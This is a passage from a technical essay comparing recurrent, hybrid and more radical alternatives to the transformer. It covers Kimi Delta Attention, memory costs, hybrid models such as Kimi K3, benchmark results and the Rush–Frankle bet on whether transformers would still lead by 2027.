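$\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ is a matrix with the decay factors on its diagonal, so each column of the state decays at its own rate. A single factor of 0.5 turns the example's state $(2.52,-0.64)$ into $(1.26,-0.32)$, which halves what every key returns. Separate factors of 1 and 0.5 give $(2.52,-0.32)$, so the key (1, 0) still returns 2.52. In small synthetic tests, such as reproducing a random sequence in reverse, Zhang and colleagues found that this layer was more accurate than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at every length up to 2,048 tokens.

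Two further refinements appeared in 2026. In Kimi Delta Attention, $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content the model erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate gates for erasing and writing, with a separate setting for every entry of the key and the value. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) instead widens the permitted ranges, letting the decay factors go down to $-1$ and $\beta_t$ up to 2. Each of the two factors in the formula can then act as a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. This gives Kimi Delta Attention the kind of tracking ability that Mamba-3 gets from its rotating state, at 96–97% of its original speed.

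### How large the memory is

Zhang and colleagues use keys and values of 128 numbers, so each head has a state of 128 by 128. SemiAnalysis reports that the state uses 32-bit numbers, so it takes up $128\times128\times4=65{,}536$ bytes. A full-attention head of the same size stores a key and a value for each token in 16-bit numbers, which takes $2\times128\times2=512$ bytes per token. The state is therefore as large as the cache for 128 tokens, about a long paragraph, and it never grows. It can also hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, so longer texts cause some interference.

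A fixed-size state saves less memory when query heads share a cache, as they do in MiniMax-M2. If each of M2's 48 query heads had its own state, a layer would need about 3.1 MB for them, as much as its current cache uses at 768 tokens. At M2's full window of 196,608 tokens, the states would still be 256 times smaller than the cache.

Speed depends partly on how much data a layer moves to generate each token. The recurrent layer has to read its entire state and write it back, which moves 131,072 bytes per head. Full attention only reads its old entries, so it moves less data until the text reaches about 256 tokens. Beyond that, its traffic keeps growing while the recurrent layer's stays constant. By SemiAnalysis's count, the recurrent layer still does less than one operation per byte moved, so the processor remains mostly idle.

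Services often reuse work when many requests begin with the same text, which is harder with a recurrent state than with a KV cache. A KV cache contains the entries for any opening passage, but a recurrent state can't be cut back to an earlier point, so the service has to save copies along the way. According to SemiAnalysis, the serving program vLLM saves Kimi K3's states every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. The memory used for stored conversations therefore still grows with their length, though slowly.

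### How these models train in parallel

The newer recurrent designs can train in parallel because their update is linear in the state and their gates depend only on the current token. In an LSTM, the leading recurrent network before the transformer, the gates also depend on the previous state, so the network cannot compute step 500 until it has finished step 499.

Training programs exploit the linear form by cutting the text into chunks. For plain linear attention, the output at position $r$ of a chunk is

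$$o_r=S_{\text{start}}\,q_r+\sum_{i\le r}v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_r).$$

The first term uses the state from the start of the chunk to account for everything before the chunk. The second is ordinary attention without a softmax, restricted to the chunk. Both are large matrix multiplications. The program updates the state once, at the end of each chunk.

For 8,192 tokens in chunks of 64, each head makes about 266,000 comparisons, compared with 33.6 million for full attention. The program also passes the state along 128 times instead of once per token. Very large chunks would bring back the quadratic growth in comparisons, and very small ones would make the processor work through the text almost token by token.

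The delta rule is harder to chunk, because each correction depends on what the earlier tokens in the same chunk have just written. But the corrections $u_r$ satisfy a simple set of equations:

$$u_r=\beta_r\Big(v_r-S_{\text{start}}\,k_r-\sum_{i<r}u_i\,(k_i\cdot k_r)\Big).$$

In the earlier example with an empty starting state, the first correction is 3. The overlap between the two keys is 0.6, so the second correction is $1-3\times0.6=-0.8$. Adding $3\times(1,0)$ and $-0.8\times(0.6,0.8)$ gives $(2.52,-0.64)$. This is the same state as before, found without computing the intermediate state. The overlaps between keys don't depend on the state, so a program can calculate them for all chunks at once and solve each chunk's equations as one matrix problem.

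DeltaNet drew little interest until Songlin Yang and colleagues published an efficient chunked method in 2024. Moonshot's program for Kimi Delta Attention uses a similar method. One kernel prepares all the chunks in parallel, and a second carries the state from chunk to chunk.

### RWKV-7, xLSTM, RetNet and Hyena

Several other well-known challengers fit into the same picture. RetNet is linear attention with a fixed decay that doesn't depend on the text, and in a comparison by Yang and colleagues it came close to a transformer, averaging 52.0% on a set of reasoning benchmarks against 52.3%. RWKV, a project led by Bo Peng, reached a relative of the delta rule in its seventh version. Its update,

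$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{Diag}(d_t)-a_t b_t^{\top}\big)+v_t k_t^{\top},$$

lets the model choose the vectors for erasing independently of the key. xLSTM is an updated LSTM from a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and its parallel variant has a matrix state with a decay much like Mamba-2's. Hyena is the outlier. It replaces attention with very long convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back they are, and so it doesn't store keys and values at all.

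### How they compare with transformers

Proponents of these designs have claimed from the beginning that they match or outperform transformers of similar size. Gu and Dao reported in 2023 that a Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. In the same year, Peng's group trained an RWKV model with 14 billion weights and reported that it performed as well as transformers of similar size. Hochreiter's group claimed in 2024 that xLSTM compared favorably with both transformers and state-space models, and followed up with a 7-billion-weight version. Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, beat Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on average in the institute's own tests. These were respectable results against open transformers of comparable size, but the models were far smaller than the leading models.

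Controlled comparisons, in which one group trains all the models on the same data, mostly support a milder version of the claims. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3% on the reasoning benchmarks, Mamba-2 54.9% and an up-to-date transformer 52.3%. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same amount of text from the same collection and found a much smaller gap, with Gated DeltaNet at 55.8%, Mamba-2 at 55.7% and the transformer at 55.4%. Mamba-3 scored 56.4% in that comparison, or 57.6% with the wider reads and writes. The two groups used different sets of benchmarks, but Gated DeltaNet's lead over the transformer probably shrank from three points to less than half a point partly because of how well each group tuned its transformer.

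*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, including Schlag, makes the ranking look even less settled. The study trained models of about 350 million weights on 15 billion tokens with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. The table shows models that use a single kind of layer throughout. Lower loss means better predictions, and speed is relative to the fastest model in the study.

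| Layer | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon | Training speed with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.413 | 2.349 | 79.7% |
| DeltaNet | 2.382 | 2.334 | 89.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.433 | 2.397 | 95.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.347 | 2.290 | 68.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.452 | 2.415 | 80.7% |

Kimi Delta Attention beats full attention with either optimizer, though it trains more slowly at 4,096 tokens. Gated DeltaNet does worse than both full attention and the plain DeltaNet it was meant to improve. Gated DeltaNet-2 comes last, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues found it the strongest of the recurrent designs they tested at 1.3 billion weights. Each figure comes from a single run, and changing the optimizer shifts the loss by about as much as changing the layer does.

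Siems and colleagues retrained Kimi Delta Attention using Hatamizadeh and colleagues' recipe but a different formula for the gate. Its average rose from the reported 52.3% to 54.1%, overtaking the 53.1% of Gated DeltaNet-2. Implementation details can evidently matter more than the differences between similar designs. Good recurrent layers probably match full attention on short texts at these sizes, but it remains unclear which of them is best.

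The evidence on speed is clearer, at least for long texts. Cerruti and colleagues found that a training step on 32,000-token texts took 3.37 seconds with full attention and 0.96 seconds with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model. Increasing the text length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly tripled the time for full attention but added only 8% for Gated DeltaNet. Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer running on vLLM. At 512 tokens, the two models took about the same time to read a prompt and generate a continuation. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took about seven times as long as Mamba-3. The transformer was still faster at reading the prompt alone, even at 16,384 tokens.

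Savings of this kind also depend on which implementation of attention is used for comparison, so a claimed saving means little unless that implementation is named. Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi (2026), in *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, tested a recurrent layer of their own design in a very small model with 4,096 tokens of context. The layer used 79% less memory than a simple version of attention, but no less than an optimized version in the style of FlashAttention. Because the model and context were so small, the result is little evidence of how the methods would compare at a million tokens.

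Proponents have become more modest about replacing attention outright. Zhang and colleagues report what they call the first fair win over full attention, but their model keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers. Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to be used mainly alongside attention, because a fixed-size state is still worse at retrieving details from the text.

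## The case for mixing, and whether a mixture is still a transformer

If recurrent layers work best alongside attention, developers don't have to choose between them. Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, who spoke against the transformer in the San Francisco debate, holds that the right building block depends on the task and the device running the model. A phone serves one user and has a few gigabytes of memory to spare, while a data center serves thousands of users at once, and when their conversations are long, the caches can take up more memory than the model.

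LFM2, which Liquid AI released in July 2025, is a mixed model for small devices. The version with 1.2 billion weights has 16 layers. Six use grouped-query attention, and ten are short convolutions, which combine each token with the two before it and so need to store very little. Liquid AI chose this mixture by testing candidate designs on the kind of processor used in phones and laptops, and reported that LFM2 ran up to twice as fast on CPUs as other models of its size. Only the six attention layers keep a KV cache, so the cache is three-eighths the size it would be if all 16 layers used attention.

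### From Jamba to the largest open models

Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in March 2024, brought hybrids into commercial use. It has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Jamba accepted 256,000 tokens and processed text three times as fast as Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts transformer. Its successor, Jamba 1.5, had 398 billion weights. Nvidia went further with Nemotron-H, replacing 92% of the attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. The FrontAIr View's *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is* reports that Nemotron-H is up to three times as fast as comparable transformers, with equal or better accuracy.

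Progress since then has not been steady. MiniMax built a large hybrid, MiniMax-01, in 2025 but returned to full attention for M2. Alibaba, however, moved its main Qwen series to a hybrid design with Qwen3.5, and Nvidia did the same with Nemotron 3. The table lists the layers in the best-known hybrids, excluding feed-forward and mixture-of-experts layers. Most of the data comes from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

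| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Share with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 7 in every 8 (Mamba) | 1 in every 8 | 12.5% |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 in every 8 (Lightning Attention) | 1 in every 8 (latent) | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 21% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 | 25% |
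| Kimi Linear 48B | 20 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 7 (latent) | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 (latent) | 26% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 (sparse) | 26% |

Lightning Attention is linear attention with a fixed decay. The Chinese company Z.ai has now adopted Moonshot's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, and combines it with latent and sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash.

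All these models keep attention in an eighth to a quarter of their layers. Reducing attention from every layer to one in four removes 75% of the cache, while reducing it further to one in eight removes only another 12.5% of the original amount. A developer who is unsure how much attention a model needs therefore gives up fairly little by stopping at a quarter.

Speed comparisons between finished models are weak evidence for any particular ratio. Ling 2.5's developers, for instance, report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens. Both models have about a trillion weights, but Raschka points out that the comparison covers the complete systems, including the number of active weights and the software, so it does not isolate the effect of Lightning Attention.

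### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the largest hybrid so far and was the strongest at its release. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-weight model Moonshot first used to compare the design with full attention.

Moonshot's model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active per token. The model accepts text and images and has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use gated multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's compressed form of full attention with a gate added to its output. SemiAnalysis found in the configuration file that the latent-attention layers sit at every fourth position up to layer 92, and that the last layer, 93, also uses latent attention. In all but one of the 93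 layers, the feed-forward part is a mixture of 896 experts. A router picks 16 of these for each token, and two more experts process every token.

K3's recurrent states take up about 434 MB however long the conversation is, at 65,536 bytes per head and 96 heads in each of 69 layers. If each of the 24 attention layers stores 576 numbers per token at 16 bits, as in DeepSeek-V2, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 29 GB. With latent attention in all 93 layers, it would take up about 112 GB.

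In a long conversation, the quarter of the layers that use attention account for nearly all of the hybrid's memory. In a conversation shorter than about 5,500 tokens, the hybrid needs more memory than an all-attention version would, because its states are larger than the cache they replace.

K3 also uses "attention residuals", which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier groups of layers by relevance, using attention scores, instead of receiving their sum. Moonshot thus removed attention from most of the processing along the text but added a form of it between layers. Raschka reports that attention residuals raise training cost by about 4% and inference cost by about 2%, for a small but consistent gain in quality.

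Moonshot says that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, its previous large model. The company attributes the gain to the new architecture and to better data and training recipes, so the figure does not isolate the effect of replacing attention.

Moonshot concedes in its launch post that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time, in overall performance. The model card gives scores for all three models on 32 reasoning, coding and agentic benchmarks, and K3 leads on nine. The table shows a selection.

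| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE-Full (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

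The AA-LCR result matters most here, because a model with mostly recurrent layers should have trouble with long documents. K3 scored higher than both closed models. On BrowseComp, it normally condenses its notes once they reach 300,000 tokens, but it still scored 90.4 when it kept everything in its million-token window. Neither test shows what a full-attention version of K3 would have scored, but both show that a large model can handle long texts with three quarters of its attention layers replaced.

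### K3.1 Pro and the end of full attention in the Kimi series

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and released the weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning. Moonshot also switched the 24 latent-attention layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, with the same limit of 2,048 selected tokens as in DeepSeek-V3.2, and kept all 69 recurrent layers. With a million tokens of context, each latent-attention layer attends to about one token in 500.

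K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't use full attention anywhere. As in DeepSeek's own models, it can still look up any earlier token, and the cache and the indexer's work still grow with the length of the text.

Moonshot reports that the new version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It ranked fourth of 215 models on that index, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). As with DeepSeek-V3.2, the extra training makes it impossible to tell how sparse attention affected quality, but the training evidently outweighed any loss.

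### Why a few attention layers go so far

An attention layer adds what it retrieves to the token's vector, and every later layer can use the result. Once layer 8 has fetched a name from page 3, layers 9 to 11 can work with it without searching again. A model therefore needs some layers that can look things up, but not necessarily all of them.

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, tested this systematically at Meta. They trained models with 1 billion weights on equal amounts of computation, varying the ratio of attention to Mamba layers from all attention, through 1:1, 1:3, 1:5 and 1:12, to no attention. They also trained models with up to 3 billion weights and tested contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. Hybrids beat models with a single kind of layer by up to 2.9% in accuracy and retrieved information from long texts more reliably. With 8,000 tokens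 of context, the pure transformer's cache took up 256 MiB, the pure Mamba model's memory took up 13.4 MiB, and the hybrids fell in between.

Bae and colleagues got the best balance of quality and speed by mixing within each layer, with some heads using attention and others using Mamba. Most large hybrids mix whole layers instead, which is simpler to build.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, studied which layers account for a hybrid's performance. They compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids, in which every second layer was either recurrent (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet) or used sliding-window attention with a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. They trained each design at four sizes, from 15 million to 104 million weights, not counting the token-embedding tables, and on six amounts of data.

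On short texts, all seven designs improved at nearly the same rate. On long documents, the hybrids differed a great deal early in training and then converged on about the same level as the transformer. Two experiments suggest why:

- Qiao and colleagues cut off one kind of layer at a time from everything more than about 2,048 tokens back. Predictions on long documents got much worse when they did this to the full-attention layers, and hardly changed when they did it to the others, even the recurrent ones.
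- They hid an item in a long text and tested after each layer whether a simple classifier could identify it from the vector at the end. In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers.

The cheaper layers mainly affected how soon the attention layers learned to retrieve. Windows of 2,048 tokens slowed this learning, an effect Qiao and colleagues call "Large-Window Laziness". A window that size already contains most of what helps to predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to search further back, whereas a 128-token window forces them to.

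The study also suggests why large models can manage with a smaller share of attention layers. The smallest models did worse on long documents when one layer in four used full attention than when one in two did, but the gap closed as the models grew. Qiao and colleagues think the smallest models had too few attention layers. An 18-layer model with attention in a quarter of its layers has four or five, while K3 has 24.

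Another of their findings fits the design of K3, which has no positional encoding in any layer. Transformers usually encode each token's position in its query and key. Qiao and colleagues removed this encoding from the full-attention layers of a hybrid with 128-token windows and 0.66 billion weights. The hybrid's average score on finding hidden items in 16,000-token texts rose from 65.9 to 82.3, compared with 67.1 for the transformer, and its results on short texts stayed the same. However, the study did not include Kimi Delta Attention, and its largest models are thousands of times smaller than K3.

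### What the recurrent layers add

If sliding windows work as well as recurrent layers, the success of hybrids is weak evidence for recurrence. Measurements on Kimi Linear partly support this reading. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimated how many tokens it takes for each channel of the model's recurrent states to lose most of its content. The median was about one token, 95% of channels took at most about 180, and only 0.6% took more than 8,000. Most channels therefore retain only recent tokens, as a short window does, although the few that last longer could still matter a great deal.

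*Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares two of Ai2's own models with 7 billion weights, the transformer Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 had trained as similarly as possible. Ai2 gave both models the same articles, books and code and recorded the loss for every token. The hybrid's loss was lower on most kinds of token, by about 0.04 on nouns, verbs and adjectives and about 0.02 on words such as "the" and "of". A difference of 0.04 means that the hybrid gave the right word about 4% more probability.

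The lead shrank toward zero when the next token continued a passage that had already appeared word for word, and it disappeared on closing brackets. Attention alone is enough in both cases. In another test with 1-billion-weight models, a purely recurrent model beat the transformer on meaningful words that were not repeats, but fell behind both the transformer and the hybrid on repeats. Ai2 suspects that recurrent layers are better at tracking things that change through a text, such as which person a pronoun refers to.

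Bae and colleagues also found that Mamba hybrids outperformed models that mix full attention with sliding windows. This suggests that it matters which lower-compute layer is combined with full attention, though Qiao and colleagues found that such differences can fade with enough training. It seems that attention does nearly all of the long-range lookup in a hybrid, and that recurrence saves memory and modestly improves prediction.

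In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that some tasks need both kinds of memory. In one of their small experiments, a model with a state of only 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact lookups wrong. Adding a single attention layer reduced the errors to zero, though it also gave the model a memory that grows with the text. Another experiment combined lookup with step-by-step tracking. The hybrid succeeded in every training run, and no other design met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. A purely recurrent model also solved the task in one run, so the experiment shows that hybrids learn it more reliably but not that the task requires a hybrid.

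### What to call a hybrid

Ai2 describes hybrids as an architecture that has begun to challenge the transformer. Moonshot calls the recurrent layer in K3 a kind of attention, which makes the model sound like a variant of the transformer. Both descriptions are defensible, and the choice between them can depend on little more than which line of research a layer came from. Manifold's question about the first AGI, for example, counts linear attention as attention. Under that rule, K3 easily qualifies as a transformer, but Nemotron 3 Nano is a borderline case because it combines information across tokens mostly in Mamba-2 layers. People usually call these state-space layers, even though they amount to linear attention with a decay.

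It is better to classify a hybrid by what it does than by its ancestry, but this gives more than one answer. In the models that Qiao and colleagues examined, attention still carries the long-range retrieval, so a hybrid resembles a transformer with layers in between that use fewer resources. For the engineers who run it, a hybrid is a different kind of system. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 broke with almost every convention that serving software relies on. For a company that sells memory, the main difference would be that the cache had shrunk by three quarters.

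### The Rush–Frankle wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made their bet in 2022. The repository for its website, *transformers-bet*, dates from March of that year. Under the terms reproduced on Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on January 1, 2027; otherwise Rush wins.

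Rush explained the bet to the Stanford linguist Chris Potts that October (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*). He said that S4, the early state-space model, had prompted it, and that he wanted to believe a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. But he already expected to lose, because large models take years of planning and a lot of computing power, which makes their developers conservative, and because chipmakers would build hardware around whatever already worked. He thought the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language models.

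Rush and Frankle had not settled what counts as "Transformer-like". Potts asked whether Frankle would win the bet if the model used any dot-product attention, and Rush replied that they would have to figure it out. Rush was equally unsure about a diffusion model made of transformer blocks.

Hybrids probably help Frankle, because "transformer-like" is looser than "transformer" and K3 keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, along with the alternating feed-forward layers and next-token prediction. Even if a strict reading excluded hybrids, one would have to lead on most benchmarks for Rush to win. K3 led its two strongest rivals on nine of 32 benchmarks, and K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index.

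Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the architectures of their leading models, so one of these models could already be a hybrid, or something even less like a transformer, without anyone outside the company being able to show it. Frankle will very likely win, because Rush would need, by January 1, a model that leads on most tasks and whose developer reveals that it is not like a transformer.

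Forecasters have disagreed about this more than one would expect. In May 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether transformers will lead most language benchmarks on the same date. The forecast was 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and had risen to 98% by the fall of 2025, with 19. Manifold's market on the wager was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Manifold traders use play money, which they may not want to tie up for long. But anyone sure in April that Frankle would win could have bought at 64 and collected 100 in January, a gain of 56%. Impatience alone is unlikely to explain why traders passed up such a gain, so some must have doubted either the transformer or the way the bet would resolve. One of them asked in the comments about "hybrid models, like Jamba". The much lower number is therefore only weak evidence that people expected a different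 technology to win.

Other Manifold questions show how far the wording can move a forecast. In April 2026, traders gave a 15% chance that transformers would lose their dominant position across deep learning before 2028. In May, they gave a 28% chance of a significant advance in frontier architecture by the end of 2026, under rules that can count a fusion of the transformer with other components as new. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* specifies which modifications a "transformer-like" model may have, and traders gave a 63% chance that the best model will fit that description. The question may stay unresolved until the developer discloses the architecture.

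## The case for a more radical break

Recurrent models and hybrids change how a model's memory works, but they still produce text one token at a time and send each token through the stack of layers once. Some researchers think this is the main flaw, and that more efficient attention would not fix it. Llion Jones of Sakana AI wants the field to search much more widely for a replacement for the transformer. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway wants models to reason without words. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants them to stop predicting tokens. All three work for companies betting on their views, so the tests of those views deserve as much attention as the arguments.

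### Jones on the local optimum

Jones, who coined the name "transformer" according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, bases his argument on what happened to recurrent networks. Before 2017 he eagerly followed papers on predicting text one character at a time. Each paper moved a gate or rearranged the layers and lowered the error slightly, he recalls in the interview *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025), perhaps from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character. Then his team tried a deep transformer and got about 1.1, and colleagues politely suggested that he had mixed up his units.

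Jones fears that much current research will become redundant in the same way. He thinks the field is stuck at a local optimum, a design that small changes can't improve much even though a far better one exists. In *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (TED Talks Daily, 2026), he blamed competition, saying that researchers assume three or four other groups have the same idea and so rush out safe papers. Transformers are also so good that few people feel the need to look for anything better. Jones has drastically cut the time he spends on them, though he grants that there is still plenty of valuable work to do on them.

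He also suspects that today's networks learn the right answers in the wrong form. His favorite example is a test that asks a network to separate two interlocking spirals of points. A standard network separates them with many short, straight boundaries, while a layer from an obscure paper draws an actual spiral. Both classify every point correctly, but only the second is likely to be right where the spiral continues past the data. Jones thinks a similar flaw explains why models can solve a PhD-level problem and then make an obvious mistake.

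The history shows that a dominant design can be far from the best one possible, but not whether this is true of the transformer or where to look for a better design. The old work on recurrent networks was also less futile than Jones suggests, since Mamba and Gated DeltaNet reuse its gates. Jones thinks that researchers have already published designs that beat the transformer, but that a rival has to be "crushingly better" before an industry with so much invested in one design will switch.

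### Kosowski on reasoning without words

Current models reason mostly by writing out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words, which they read back as they go. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, object that a model reasoning this way has to turn each intermediate result into tokens before it can continue. They cite evidence that reasoning and language rely on partly separate systems in the human brain. Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that developers have in effect glued chain of thought onto the transformer.

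The channel is narrow, by a rough calculation. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, while the vector MiniMax-M2 uses to pick that token has 3,072 numbers, or 49,152 bits at 16 bits each.

This overstates the loss, because later tokens can also use the keys and values in the KV cache. But that information only moves upward through the layers. What layer 40 computes for one token can reach only higher layers when the model processes later tokens. A standard transformer can send a result from the top layers back to the bottom only by outputting it as tokens.

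Users increasingly expect models to stay on course through long tasks, but *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which written reasoning broke down on problems longer than those in training. This is a real concern, though the experiments date from 2025 and models that reason in writing have improved a great deal since. The paper also estimates that a generic simulation of the brain would need billions of tokens for a single step of reasoning, which matters only if a model has to imitate the brain that closely.

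### Looped models

The simplest way to think longer without writing is to run the same layers again. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues tested this at a fairly large scale in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model encodes the input as $e$, applies a block of four transformer layers over and over, and then decodes the result. Each round computes

$$s_{r+1}=R(e,s_r),$$

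where $s_r$ is the internal state after $r$ rounds and $R$ is the repeated block. Training used a random number of rounds, so that users could choose how many to run. The model had 3.5 billion weights and trained on 800 billion tokens. Its results on reasoning tests improved with more rounds, up to about the computation of an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, open the missing route from the top of the stack to the bottom. Their model adds the final state for one token, $h_{t-1}$, to the input for the next:

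$$u_t=e_t+W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{t-1}).$$

Here $e_t$ is the usual token vector, $W$ is a learned matrix and "norm" rescales the state. Computing this exactly would force training to go token by token again. Huang and colleagues avoid that by running most training passages through the model twice and using the states from the first pass in the second.

The models tested had 60 million to 778 million weights. At a fixed model size, models with feedback reached the plain transformer's loss with up to 48% less computation, though they needed more computation when training data was scarce. But in every fitted case, a plain transformer enlarged to use the same computation reached a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower than the model with feedback. The larger model costs more to run, so feedback could still be worthwhile for a service with many users.

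### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model drew far more attention. Guan Wang and colleagues at the startup Sapient Intelligence published it in 2025. The model has only 27 million weights. Its fast module updates several times for each update of its slow one, and an outer loop feeds the result back in to be refined again. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 34.5%.

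The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then removed or replaced parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The model scored 32% on the foundation's hidden puzzles. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the result by only about five percentage points. The outer loop mattered much more, as a single round of refinement added 13 points. A version trained only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles still solved 31% of the public set, compared with 41% after full training. Much of the performance therefore came from practice on the test puzzles themselves.

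Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung went further and replaced both modules with a single two-layer network. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and scored 45%. Repeated refinement evidently helps on these puzzles, but the original model's hierarchy seems to contribute little. Neither model handles language, and both modules of the original consist of transformer layers.

Sakana's entry is further from the transformer. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, object that most networks ignore the timing of activity in the brain. In their model, each artificial neuron has a small network of its own that processes the recent history of its inputs. The model also doesn't read its answer from the neurons' current activity. It uses their synchronization, which for neurons $i$ and $j$ is essentially

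$$\sum_{\tau\le t} z_i(\tau)\,z_j(\tau),$$

a sum that becomes large when the two are active at the same moments. The computation runs through a series of internal "ticks" and can stop early on an easy input. The largest test was on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where the model got 72.5% right. Much simpler image models do better. Jones, a co-author, values the design for what it does naturally, such as spending more time on harder problems, and not for its scores.

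### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway's Dragon Hatchling is a language model, which makes it easier to compare with a transformer. Kosowski and colleagues derive it from a network of neurons that strengthen their connections when they fire together. In the GPU version, this strengthening becomes a form of linear attention in which a single vector, $x_t$, serves as both key and query.

$x_t$ is unusually large. A key in Kimi Delta Attention has 128 numbers, while $x_t$ in a Hatchling with 25 million weights has 32,768, one for each neuron. None is negative, and only about 5% are nonzero at any time. If the active neurons were random, two tokens would share only about one in twenty of them, so a new entry would do little damage to old ones.

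This makes the memory very large. Each layer's state has 256 numbers per neuron, or 8.4 million in total. The layers share one set of weights but have separate states, so with ten layers the 25-million-weight model would have a state of 84 million numbers, more than three times its number of weights. By comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and about 109 million numbers in its recurrent states. The Hatchling's memory doesn't grow with the text, but a large Hatchling would need an enormous one for every user.

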